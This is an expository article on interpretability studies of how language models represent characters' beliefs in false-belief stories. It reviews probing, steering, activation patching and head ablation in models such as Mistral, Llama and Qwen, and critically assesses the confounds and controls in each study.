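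p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers fit a separate probe for each label at each place in the model and measure each probe's accuracy on texts not used to fit it.

### Two views in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B

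Zhu and colleagues probed the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. For each label, the table gives the result for the best of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads, averaged over 100 random splits of the data into training and test texts.

| Label | Guessing | Best head | True-belief stories | False-belief stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
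| Reader's view | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Character's view | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| Both views at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

The reader's view could be decoded from many attention heads. For most heads, decoding the character's view was no more accurate than guessing, and the exceptions were in the middle layers. In DeepSeek-7B, too, the reader's view was easier to decode than the character's.

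Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models represent their own beliefs and those of others. Calling the reader's view the model's own belief overstates the result, because the label only records whether the statement is true in the story. The 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still relies on the study and takes the decoding to mean that "the model keeps the two perspectives apart". Whether the decoding shows this depends on what the probes detected.

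### A perfect probe that finds no belief

Suppose one layer of a model stores only two numbers about Sean's story. The first is 1 if Sean saw the move and 0 if he missed it. The second is 1 if the book is now in the basket and 0 if it is in the box. In half the stories, the book starts in the basket.

| Story | Activations | False-belief story? | Sean thinks the book is in the … |
|---|---|---|---|
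| Box to basket, Sean away | (0, 1) | yes | box |
| Box to basket, Sean watches | (1, 1) | no | basket |
| Basket to box, Sean away | (0, 0) | yes | basket |
| Basket to box, Sean watches | (1, 0) | no | box |

A probe trained to label stories as "false-belief" can be right every time using only the first number. But you can't tell from that number where Sean thinks the book is, because it is 0 in both false-belief stories, and he thinks the book is in the box in one and in the basket in the other. Jamali and colleagues trained their classifier on this kind of label.

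Probing for the location Sean has in mind is a harder test. When plotted, the four pairs of numbers form the corners of a square, with the two "box" stories at opposite corners and the two "basket" stories at the other two. No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe can get at most three of the four stories right. If a linear probe scores above 75% on an even mix of such stories, the activations must contain more than these two separate facts.

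A more flexible classifier can draw a curved boundary and score 100%, but the classifier has then computed Sean's belief itself, and the model may never have done so. Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer of 256 units, which were more accurate overall. Their scores are weaker evidence about the model than the linear probes' scores, because the more flexible probes may have computed the beliefs themselves.

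Noor's four texts form the same square. The label for her view is "true" if she saw the swap and the statement is true, or if she missed it and the statement is false. Zhu and colleagues compared their ten best heads with a baseline of 75%, and all ten beat it. A probe limited to the two separate facts could reach 75% only by scoring 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other, but the best head did about equally well on both. These heads therefore seem to carry information beyond those two facts.

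The margin is small, though, and less certain than the published p-values suggest. The researchers corrected for testing ten heads, but they had picked those ten from 1,024. Their 100 splits also reuse the same stories, so they are not independent tests.

The probe for both views at once has an easier task, although its 79% accuracy against a guessing rate of 25% seems more impressive. Each of its four labels corresponds to one corner of the square, and a linear classifier can pick out every corner. The probe could score 100% using only whether Noor saw the swap and whether the statement is true.

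### Pushing activations along the probe's direction

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the information the probes decoded. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes (16 heads gave the steadiest results) and added a fixed amount to each head's output in the direction given by a probe's weights. The model answered written questions during this intervention, each with two lettered options, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. "Both" in the table is the share of scenarios in which the model answered both the true-belief (TB) and false-belief (FB) versions correctly.

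| Direction of the push | Mistral TB / FB | Mistral both | DeepSeek TB / FB | DeepSeek both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% / 33% | 31% | 73% / 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% / 33% | 32% | 72% / 49% | 40% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96% / 30% | 29% | 73% / 50% | 42% |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84% / 49% | 41% | 65% / 46% | 44% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85% / 66% | 58% | 63% / 74% | 38% |

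Pushing activations towards "true for the character" changed little in either model, even though this direction comes from the probe for the character's view. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal for the reader's view outweighed its effect. The last direction, from the probe for both views, doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories.

This last result has a simpler explanation than a change in the character's recorded belief. "True for the character, false for the reader" covers cases where Noor missed the swap and the statement is false, so a push towards it may just be a push towards "Noor missed the swap". That would raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief ones, as happened in both models. DeepSeek's accuracy rose 27 points on false-belief stories and fell 10 on true-belief ones, while the share of scenarios it got fully right rose by one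 point.

Separating sensitivity from bias, as in the earlier analysis of OLMo 2, supports this reading for Mistral. If every wrong answer is counted as a choice of the other option, Mistral's criterion *c* fell from 1.0 to 0.3, meaning it became much more likely to give the outdated answer. Its sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 1.2 to 1.4. DeepSeek's d′ rose from about 0.5 to 1.0. With 100 scenarios, either rise could be due to chance. Reducing a bias can still improve answers, and Mistral got both versions right far more often.

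Some of the improvement also came from the answer format. Before the push, Mistral sometimes wrote the right belief next to the wrong letter, which the researchers counted as an error. Three of the first nine corrected answers printed in the paper had originally been errors of this kind.

The direction also worked on ToMi, the program-generated stories, where steering along it raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0% and its accuracy on all questions from 66.0% to 67.9%. MMLU scores hardly changed, so steering did not disrupt the model in general.

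### Twelve models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, repeated the probing on BigToM with 12 models. They used Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each in base and chat versions, and five sizes of Pythia, one of them also in a chat version. They probed the residual stream (the full list of activations that each layer passes to the next) instead of single heads.

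The reader's view was easy to decode in every model, with 95% accuracy even in the smallest Pythia. The character's view became decodable in the middle layers, with higher accuracy in larger models. Accuracy reached around 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, which was trained on about a seventh as much text.

Chat training helped small models most, raising the accuracy of the best Llama 2 probe by 20 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 11 at 13 billion and 5 at 70 billion. The best probe for each of the three Llama 2 chat models scored above 80%. That is clearly more than a linear probe could get from what Noor saw and what happened as separate facts, so these results are better evidence than Zhu and colleagues' that a model combines the two.

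In the early layers of all 12 models, the probes for the character's view did worse than guessing. Bortoletto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and they report that Zhu and colleagues' program replaces all such values with 50%. One way this could happen is if three of Noor's texts are in the training set and the fourth is in the test set, because a linear probe that fits three corners of the square will always give the fourth the wrong label. Keeping all versions of a scenario in the same set prevents this.

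Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the prompt and measured how well probes still decoded each view. Stating Noor's initial belief in the story improved decoding of the character's view. Putting ten random tokens before the statement made that decoding worse, as did adding an unrelated second statement. Accuracy also generally fell when a note said that the statement referred to the end of the story, although the note should have helped. Accuracy for the reader's view stayed at about 95% or more throughout. A probe's accuracy on one wording may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, at least for the character's view.

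### What shuffled labels can and cannot rule out

A probe on the largest Llama 2 has more than 8,000 weights, so it might fit chance patterns in the training texts. To check for this, Bortoletto and colleagues trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these probes performed at chance. They also trained probes on only the directions along which the activations vary most, using between 2 and 1,000 directions. These probes generally kept most of the accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the original activations had.

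They conclude that the probes capture structured beliefs rather than spurious correlations, but the controls don't support so strong a conclusion. A probe trained on random labels should score 50% on held-out texts however flexible it is, because nothing can predict those labels. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with a phrase such as "does not see" as well as their link with Noor's belief, so it can't show which of the two the probe detects. Using fewer dimensions makes memorisation less likely, but those dimensions could still record the phrase.

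John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 work inspired the shuffled control. They designed a stricter control in which each word keeps the same random label in training and testing. A flexible probe can learn these labels, so comparing its accuracy on real and random labels shows how much of that accuracy could come from the probe's own capacity.

To rule out a particular correlate, researchers need a baseline aimed at it, such as a classifier that is given only the text and none of the model's activations. *MuSeToM* (2026) is a set of stories about sensory cues that may change a character's belief. A classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the cue predicted the type of change with 67.8% balanced accuracy. The *MuSeToM* researchers note that this may reflect flaws in the wording or real differences in the strength of the evidence. Either way, a probe has to do better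 than such a classifier before its score is good evidence about the model.

Stories about outdated photographs and signs can serve as another baseline. One of Tsvilodub and colleagues' control stories is about bus schedules printed before a departure time changed. If a probe trained on false-belief stories also responds to this story, it has probably learned to detect outdated information in general.

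Researchers can also test the probe on another character in the same story, much as Rivière and colleagues asked about Marta. A probe that has learned only "somebody was away" will give the same result for both characters, even when the two believe the object is in different places.

### Steering with the difference between right and wrong answers

Bortoletto and colleagues also steered the models, mainly by adding an average difference in activations, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did with "thinks". This method needs no probe. Here the difference was between the right and the wrong answer to each story. They compared this with the probe-based method of Zhu and colleagues. Accuracy on questions about a character's belief changed as follows:

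| Model | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 56% → 70% | 56% → 72% | 55% → 57% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 84% → 97% | 56% → 94% | 47% → 91% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% → 99% | 87% → 97% | 78% → 95% |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 69% → 92% | 75% → 97% | 56% → 89% |

The probe-based method raised the share of scenarios that the 13-billion-parameter chat model got fully right from 47% to 59%, while the new method raised it to 91%.

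Accuracy rose on both kinds of story, so a shift towards the outdated answer cannot explain the improvement. The models became much better at choosing the right answer, but they may have done so without taking Noor's perspective. The added vector is the difference between right and wrong answers, so it may carry whatever makes an answer look right to the model. Adding it also raised accuracy in every model on control stories in which the event changes nothing, for example when a musician starts to play while Noor is making the drink. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere, but it also suggests that part of the effect has nothing to do with false beliefs.

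The smallest models may have chosen the same letter every time. Without steering, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored exactly 44% on true-belief stories, on false-belief stories and on both together, in all three tasks. Always choosing the same letter would produce this pattern if the correct letter were the same in both versions of a scenario.

*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2025) examines what steering changes inside a newer model, Gemma-3-4B. Steering raised its accuracy on 1,000 BigToM scenarios from 32.5% to 46.7%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Probes for 45 "cognitive actions" showed the largest increases for perceiving and valuing emotions, and decreases for questioning. Chulo and Joshi infer that emotional understanding produces the improvement, but the fact that activations and answers changed together doesn't show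 that one caused the other. The main lesson is that a steering vector with "belief" in its name can change many other things.

### What newer models add

Llama 2, Pythia, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B all date from 2023. Researchers have since probed stronger open models, though mostly with different questions.

The most direct follow-up is *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, by Steele, Wen and Han. Their texts state both a belief and a fact, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct perfectly distinguished the colour in the belief clause from the colour in the reality clause in layers 1 to 28, while probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. The researchers kept related texts on the same side of the train-test split. A perfect score as early as layer 1 is unsurprising because the word "believes"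 comes just before the colour. The probe shows that the model marks which clause a word belongs to, but not that it can infer a belief from what somebody saw. The study also found that the part of the activations that controls the answer does not encode which clause the colour came from, as discussed with the interventions in the next section.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) decoded beliefs from the activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in strategic games. The decoded beliefs could be substantially more accurate than the models' stated beliefs, so the gap between the two persists in larger models. Such a gap can mean that the model fails to use information it has computed, or that the probe has combined information that the model keeps separate.

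### Criteria for a represented belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for a decodable pattern to count as a belief, which a pattern can meet to a greater or lesser degree. The requirements are meant for a model's own beliefs, so some need changing for a belief that the model attributes to Sean.

**Accuracy.** A model's own beliefs should mostly be true on subjects it can be expected to know, because true beliefs help to explain its success. A record of Sean's belief should instead match what Sean would believe given the story, even when he is wrong. This is easier to check in one respect, because the story's author decides what Sean saw. But Herrmann and Levinstein show that accuracy alone proves little. Probes that were over 80% accurate on common facts fell to 40–60% when the researchers added negated sentences such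 as "Paris is not the capital of France", because the probes had learned something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences. Similarly, a probe for Sean's belief could have learned only the object's old location, which coincides with what Sean thinks in false-belief stories.

**Coherence.** If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should reject the statement that Paris is not in France, and rewording a statement should not change whether the model accepts it. A record of Sean's beliefs should meet the same standard, but it must be allowed to contradict Anna's beliefs and the facts. It should also distinguish between descriptions that Sean doesn't know refer to the same thing. Suppose the box is Anna's birthday present and Sean doesn't know it. He thinks that the book is in the box, but he doesn't think that it is in Anna's present. A good record of his beliefs should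 distinguish between the two descriptions. Sean may also hold beliefs that contradict each other, and a correct record would then include the contradiction.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work for cities, numbers and any other subject. For attributed beliefs, the method should also work for different characters and for different reasons why they missed something. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Attention heads that predicted well on BigToM tended to do so on ToMi (correlation 0.86), though the directions that the probes found were only moderately similar.

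A truth probe may not be the right tool for decoding a character's belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared two probes in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, one trained for truth and the other trained to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from other falsehoods. The directions the probes learned were almost at right angles, so these models seem to represent what people believed separately from what is true. The researchers also warn that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

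**Use.** The model should rely on the pattern when it produces its output, in the way one would expect of a belief. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and defines beliefs by their effect on behaviour, whether or not they are correct. Herrmann and Levinstein find the use requirement hard to test for a model's own beliefs, because the same belief can lead to a truthful answer or a lie, depending on what else is going on in the model.

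If researchers change the model's record of Sean's belief from "box" to "basket", the model should predict that Sean will look in the basket, say the book is there and be surprised to find it in the box. Its answers about where the book really is and what Anna thinks should stay the same. The steering experiments on BigToM scored only questions about what the character believes or does, so they could not detect whether the model's representation of the facts had changed too.

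## Interventions on the model's internal state

Steering shifts a model's activations in the same direction for every story. In an interchange intervention, which is more precise, researchers run the model on two stories, copy one part of its activations from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts.

### Copying activations between two stories

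Suppose a researcher suspects that part of the model's activations at the end of "Sean thinks the book is in the" represents Sean's belief. In the donor story, Sean sees the book moved from the box to the basket, and the model answers "basket". In the receiving story, he misses the move, and the model answers "box". The researcher copies the suspected part from the donor run over the same part of the receiving run, and the later layers continue from the altered activations. If that part does represent Sean's belief, the answer should change from "box" to "basket".

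Researchers usually score this as a forced choice. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of story pairs in which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. A pair counts as a success if the copy moves the log-odds from +2 to −1.5, but as a failure if it moves them only to +0.5, even though that shift is still large.

A high score can also be misleading. Activations close to the output mostly encode the next word, so copying them from a story whose answer is "basket" makes any story end in "basket", regardless of what the model represents about Sean. Researchers can detect this by choosing pairs of stories for which the hypothesis predicts an answer that is correct for neither story. Also, if disrupting the model tends to make it answer with the book's real location, every change from "box" to "basket" will look like a success. Researchers can detect this bias by copying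 activations in both directions between the stories.

### Beer, coffee and tea

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, intervened on the internal state of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They wrote their own set of stories, called CausalToM, because changing one detail in existing stories often made the rest incoherent. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer what one of them believes a container holds. Under the rules in the prompt, characters have beliefs only about their own actions and what they could observe, and the model should otherwise answer "unknown". The correct answer is therefore "coffee" for Carla's belief about the cup and "unknown" for her belief about the bottle.

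Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers about 95% of these questions correctly, and 92% when the story also says who can see whom. The researchers ran each experiment on 80 examples that the model got right.

Each container in these stories is filled with one drink, which never changes, so no character holds a false belief and the right answer is always the real drink or "unknown". The stories test whether a model distinguishes knowledge from ignorance, which is less than a false-belief story requires.

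In the most informative experiment, the original question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The answer is "coffee", the second drink in the story. In the donor story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then pours another new drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token before the answer, one layer at a time.

| Layer of the copy | New answer to the original question | What the copied activations seem to hold |
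|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | beer | "the first drink in the story" |
| After 56 | tea | the word "tea" |

"Beer" is the wrong answer to both stories, and it makes sense only if the middle layers hold the position of the right drink. The right drink comes first in the donor story, and beer comes first in the original. Prakash and colleagues report that the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases and that the change to "beer" was consistent across layers 34 to 52.

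### How the model finds the drink

The researchers explain this with a mechanism they call a lookback. The model stores one copy of a label with a piece of information and another copy where it will need that information later. Attention matches the two copies and retrieves the information stored with the first. The labels, called ordering IDs, record whether a character, container or drink came first or second.

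For the question about Carla and the cup, the steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" hold the labels "second character" and "second container".
2. In layers 33 to 38, the activations at "coffee" hold copies of both labels, along with a label for the coffee itself, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, and copies of their labels reach the last token by about layer 34. Attention matches them with the copies at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
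4. The last token holds "second drink" until about layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this label to find "coffee" and fetches the word.

Each step has its own experiment. For the second step, the donor is the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. The researchers copied the donor's activations at "coffee" and "beer" to the same words in the original, so only the labels changed. The answer switched to "beer", most reliably when they did this in layers 33 to 38.

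For the first step, the hypothesis predicts that changing the labels at the characters and containers won't change the answer, because both copies change and still match. The answer did stay the same. When the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only one copy could change, the answer switched. These two results together are hard to explain without something like matching labels.

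The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. These two and the model described above were the only ones of the 15 tested to exceed 80% accuracy on both kinds of story, so the account describes how models that are good at the task do it. The instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, for instance, scored 52% and 36%.

### When one character can see the other

Some stories add the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob believes the cup contains coffee. In this experiment, Bob can see Carla in the donor story but not in the original, and the answer should change from "unknown" to the drink.

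| Where the researchers copied activations | Layers in which the answer changed |
|---|---|
| The sentence about who can see whom | 10 to 23 |
| The question and the tokens after it | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Neither copy works alone between layers 24 and 31. Prakash and colleagues infer that a third lookback happens in these layers, and that copying only one side leaves mismatched labels. They haven't settled what this lookback fetches. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences lowered the intervention's accuracy, so they suggest that the lookback fetches Carla's label, which the model then uses to find the coffee.

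On this account, the model works out Bob's belief about the cup while it processes the question. Until then, it carries forward only who filled what and who could see whom. This bears on whether a model has a record of a character's belief before anyone asks about it, but the evidence is limited. The sentence about who can see whom comes just before the question, so the model had little text in which to combine the facts earlier.

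The researchers also used BigToM, a dataset that does contain false beliefs. They copied activations from true-belief stories into false-belief ones and vice versa, and the answer switched to the other option in much the same pattern across layers. They call this evidence preliminary because they could not run all of their experiments on BigToM. The directions that carried the labels also differed considerably between the two datasets, which is a problem for meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement.

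With a third character, container and drink added, none of the three models reliably solved the version in which characters can see one another.

### Belief and reality in one text

The texts about Anna's cup in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* put a belief (blue) in conflict with a fact (red). After each text, the model completes one of three sentences:

- "Anna thinks the cup is …" (belief question)
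- "In fact the cup is …" (fact question)
- "The cup is …" (bare question)

The model's answer is whichever of four colours it assigns the highest probability to. When asked the bare question, which tests its default behaviour, the model answers with the real colour in 75–100% of cases.

Steele, Wen and Han used Distributed Alignment Search to look for the parts of the activations that control these answers. The method searches for a few directions, here eight among thousands, such that copying the activations along only those directions, rather than all the activations at a token, gives the donor's answer. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and tested the directions on texts they hadn't used in the search.

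They first searched at the colour words. The directions that controlled the answer to the belief question also controlled the answer to the fact question, at almost full strength:

| Model | Effect on the other question, as a share of the effect on its own |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95% |
| Mistral-7B | 89% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87% |
| Random directions | 3% |

The researchers call these directions the value slot. If the model stored "blue, according to Anna" as a unit, directions found with belief questions should have little effect on its answer to the fact question. But the result may mean only that the model encodes a colour in the same way in both sentences.

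The slot also seems to hold beliefs that the model has to infer, which are more relevant to false-belief stories. In one text, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. In the base models, directions found with either stated or inferred beliefs controlled the other kind at 74–97% of full strength. Changing the text so that Carol saw the other painter changed the answer about 99% of the time. When a text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence afterwards about which painter the character saw changed the answer in at most 5% of cases.

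### What selects the belief or the fact

If the slot does not distinguish between the two colours, something else must determine which one the model names. The researchers found it at the last token of the question and called it the router.

Their test uses a donor text about a different object in a third colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green". They copy a few directions from the donor into the end of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red". If the directions carry a colour, the answer should become "green". If they carry an instruction to report the belief, it should become "blue", which is what Anna thinks. The answer was always the believed colour, never the donor's. When the donor text was about reality, the model always answered a belief question with the real colour. Both results held in every model they tested, with 90 test texts per model.

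The models use separate routers for belief and reality. Substituting one for the other produced at most 28% of the effect in the Qwen models and almost none in Mistral and OLMo 2.

The researchers then removed the router from ordinary runs, without copying anything from a donor. Each column shows accuracy with and without the matching router.

| Model | Belief question | Fact question |
|---|---|---|
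| OLMo-2-7B | 95.6% → 0% | 100% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The models' answers shifted towards the competing colour, so the models had not just lost track of the text. Removing random directions, or the router for the other question, had little effect. These results are good evidence that the models rely on the router directions to distinguish a stated belief from a stated fact.

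The probe that scored perfectly in the previous section found information that is present at the colour word but lies outside the value slot, the part that controls which colour the model names.

The model may still use that information. Attention must rely on some difference between the two words to retrieve "blue" for Anna and "red" for reality, and this could be the difference that the probe detected. Steele, Wen and Han suspect that the router is close to one of the labels in a lookback, but they haven't tested the attention step itself.

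The experiments have several limits:

- They cover models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a small set of short templates.
- Qwen2.5-7B met the researchers' accuracy requirement for both questions in only one of five samples of texts, although the 14-billion-parameter version met it in all five.
- One control failed. Copying the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer, much as adding the "think" vector to sentences with "thinks" did. In Mistral the control was uninformative, because the result (0.667) was barely different from the random baseline (0.633).

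The most important limit for Sean's story is that the router experiments used beliefs stated outright, so the model only had to pick the right sentence. Inferred beliefs use the same value slot, but the experiments don't show that the same router separates an inferred belief from reality.

### Beliefs, paintings and yesterday

A router that selects "according to Anna" might also select "according to the painting". *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested this possibility with texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other texts put the second colour in a dream, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. Formal theories of meaning treat these cases separately because they permit different inferences. The term "mental spaces" comes from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who described all these cases as products of one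 operation.

The researchers searched for directions that select the second colour in one kind of text, then applied them unchanged to the other kinds.

| Model | Success on the same kind | Success on other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 |

The same number of random directions succeeded 28–38% of the time. On the transfer index, 0 is the success rate of random directions and 1 is the success rate on the same kind of text. The researchers decided in advance to count a score of at least 0.7 as a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, although the lowest of the three runs fell just short in both Qwen (0.67) and Falcon (0.66).

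Belief was no more separate from hypothetical situations than from the other kinds of text. If anything, painting stood out, because its directions transferred less well. This result is an internal counterpart to the false-photograph control, and it suggests that these models use a general mechanism, not a special system for minds, to keep beliefs separate from facts.

The same researchers found that the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could not reliably keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact, so its routing may differ from that of models that can. The directions would also transfer between any two kinds of text if they carried the colour itself. Steele and colleagues checked for this for paintings by using donors with a different colour, and the donor's colour appeared at most 13% of the time.

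The sharing also has limits. In larger models, the router for what Anna believes now had no effect on the answer about what she *used to* believe, and vice versa. Beliefs about beliefs also had their own router, although they used the same value slot as simple beliefs. Each of these findings comes from a single model.

### Whether the search creates what it finds

A method that searches for directions that change the answer may find some that the model never uses. Sutter and colleagues raise this objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). In Steele and colleagues' summary, if researchers may link a hypothesis to the activations with any function, however complicated, they can make any network fit any algorithm. They would then learn nothing about the model from a successful intervention. The same objection applies to flexible probes.

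One reply is to restrict the search. Steele, Wen and Han allow only straight directions, and Prakash and colleagues choose from a fixed list of directions computed from the model's own activations. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the lookback experiments also work when the researchers copy all the activations at a token, which requires no search. The objection therefore applies mainly to the claim that a particular small set of directions carries the information, and only weakly to their claims about which tokens and layers matter.

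Random baselines are another safeguard, and they matter more than one might expect. In one test on Qwen2.5-3B, copying a single random direction produced the donor's answer 58% of the time:

| What the researchers copied | Donor's answer |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 58% |
| The average difference between the two kinds of context | 58% |
| One learned direction | 88% |
| Four learned directions | 100% |

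Steering needs the same check against random directions. When Steele and colleagues added an average difference to the activations instead of copying it, the answer changed in 48% of cases, which is within the 16–58% range for 20 random directions of the same strength. A single random direction would not have been a reliable comparison, since the results of three draws at one layer ranged from 2% to 57%.

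Still, a search designed to change answers should easily outperform random directions. A stricter test would run the same search on an untrained copy of the model. If the search succeeded there too, its success on the trained model would be weak evidence about what training had produced.

Results are more convincing when the search wasn't designed to produce them. For example, the search for belief directions didn't require them to control the fact question as well. Removing directions from ordinary runs answers the objection most directly, because removing something the model doesn't use shouldn't change its answers. Steele, Wen and Han report this test for two models, one of which answered only 60% of the belief questions correctly before the removal.

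### Attention heads and belief

Researchers can also remove whole components. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses about language models, runs experiments and checks the results. In one project, the system looked for "belief heads", attention heads that matter especially for questions about beliefs.

Each prompt states a belief that contradicts a fact the model learned in training. After "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles", the model completes either "James thinks the final is held in" or "In reality, the final is held in". The correct answers are Los Angeles and New Jersey, respectively. Whichever of the two answers has the higher summed log probability counts as the model's choice.

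To find candidate heads, the system measured how strongly the score of the right answer responds to small changes in each head's weights. It then set the output of the top-ranked heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, the results were:

| Heads removed | Belief question | Fact question | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

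Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 1% and 3%. Removing random heads had little effect on the answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have separate heads for reporting someone's belief and for stating the facts when someone believes otherwise.

The heads' roles look different if we count how often the model names the *believed* answer. The intact model names it on 86% of belief questions and 22% of fact questions. Without the head in layer 4, the figures are 34% and 29%, so the model barely distinguishes the two kinds of question. Without the other three heads, they are 100% and 79%. The model's answers still depend on the question, but it is strongly biased towards the place mentioned in the prompt. Those three heads seem mainly to counteract that bias.

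Even the head in layer 4 may have little to do with belief. Los Angeles is the only place in the prompt, so a head that copies an answer from the text would produce the same result. Steele, Wen and Han found that a model with 3 billion parameters got 94% of questions about nested beliefs right when the text mentioned only one colour, but 28% when it mentioned two. One could test the head in layer 4 by replacing "James believes" with "An old brochure says". If removing the head still does the same damage, the head isn't specific to beliefs.

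Pythia models score at chance on the stories about moved objects, so Pythia-1B can have "belief heads" and still fail to work out a belief from what a character saw. In two small Qwen models, the head that mattered most for belief questions was in the first layer, where the activations contain little more than information about individual words. A head there is more likely to respond to a word such as "thinks" than to a belief the model has worked out.

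The system also tried to improve answers by using a probe to identify the type of question and then amplifying the matching heads. This raised accuracy on facts the probe wasn't trained on by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B. A written hint added at most 3.1. But the largest gain came in Pythia-410M, where the system had failed to locate the heads cleanly, so better answers don't confirm the proposed mechanism.

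### Damage to other abilities

The small change in perplexity shows that removing the heads does not severely damage the model overall, but it can't show that the damage is limited to beliefs. Perplexity averages over all kinds of text, so it might hardly change if the model lost one skill, such as copying a name from an earlier sentence. The system also required that accuracy on plain fact questions, with no belief in the prompt, fall by no more than 10 points. This limits the loss of knowledge learned in training, but the model may still have become worse at using information from the prompt.

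The same question arises for changes to a model's weights. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that Wu and colleagues, in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025), identified very sparse patterns of parameters that, when disturbed, make theory-of-mind answers worse. A small set of parameters can matter for beliefs because it matters for something more basic, such as tracking word order.

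A fairer test would include fact and memory questions about the same stories after the intervention, along with questions about outdated photographs. The component is specific to beliefs only if the intervention worsens answers to the belief questions and not to the others.

### Changing a report without changing what follows from it

An intervention can change a model's answer about a fact without changing what the model infers from that fact. In another experiment, Steele and colleagues gave models an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. They then searched separately for directions that control the colour the model outputs and directions that control the recipient.

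| Model and directions copied | Named colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, found with colour questions | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, found with recipient questions | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B, found with colour questions | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B, found with recipient questions | 29% | 100% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the researchers could make the model name a different colour every time without ever changing who received the object. The colour and the recipient were much less completely separated in Falcon3-3B.

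The texts in this experiment describe no beliefs, but the same thing could happen with the passage about Sean. Directions that change "Sean thinks the book is in the" from "box" to "basket" might leave "Sean goes to get the book from the" unchanged. They would then control how the model reports Sean's belief, but not a record that the model also uses to predict his actions. The CausalToM questions are only about what a character believes, and Steele, Wen and Han state that their texts don't test predictions of action. The 192 passages by Trott and colleagues already include both endings, so researchers could run this test on any open model that completes both correctly.
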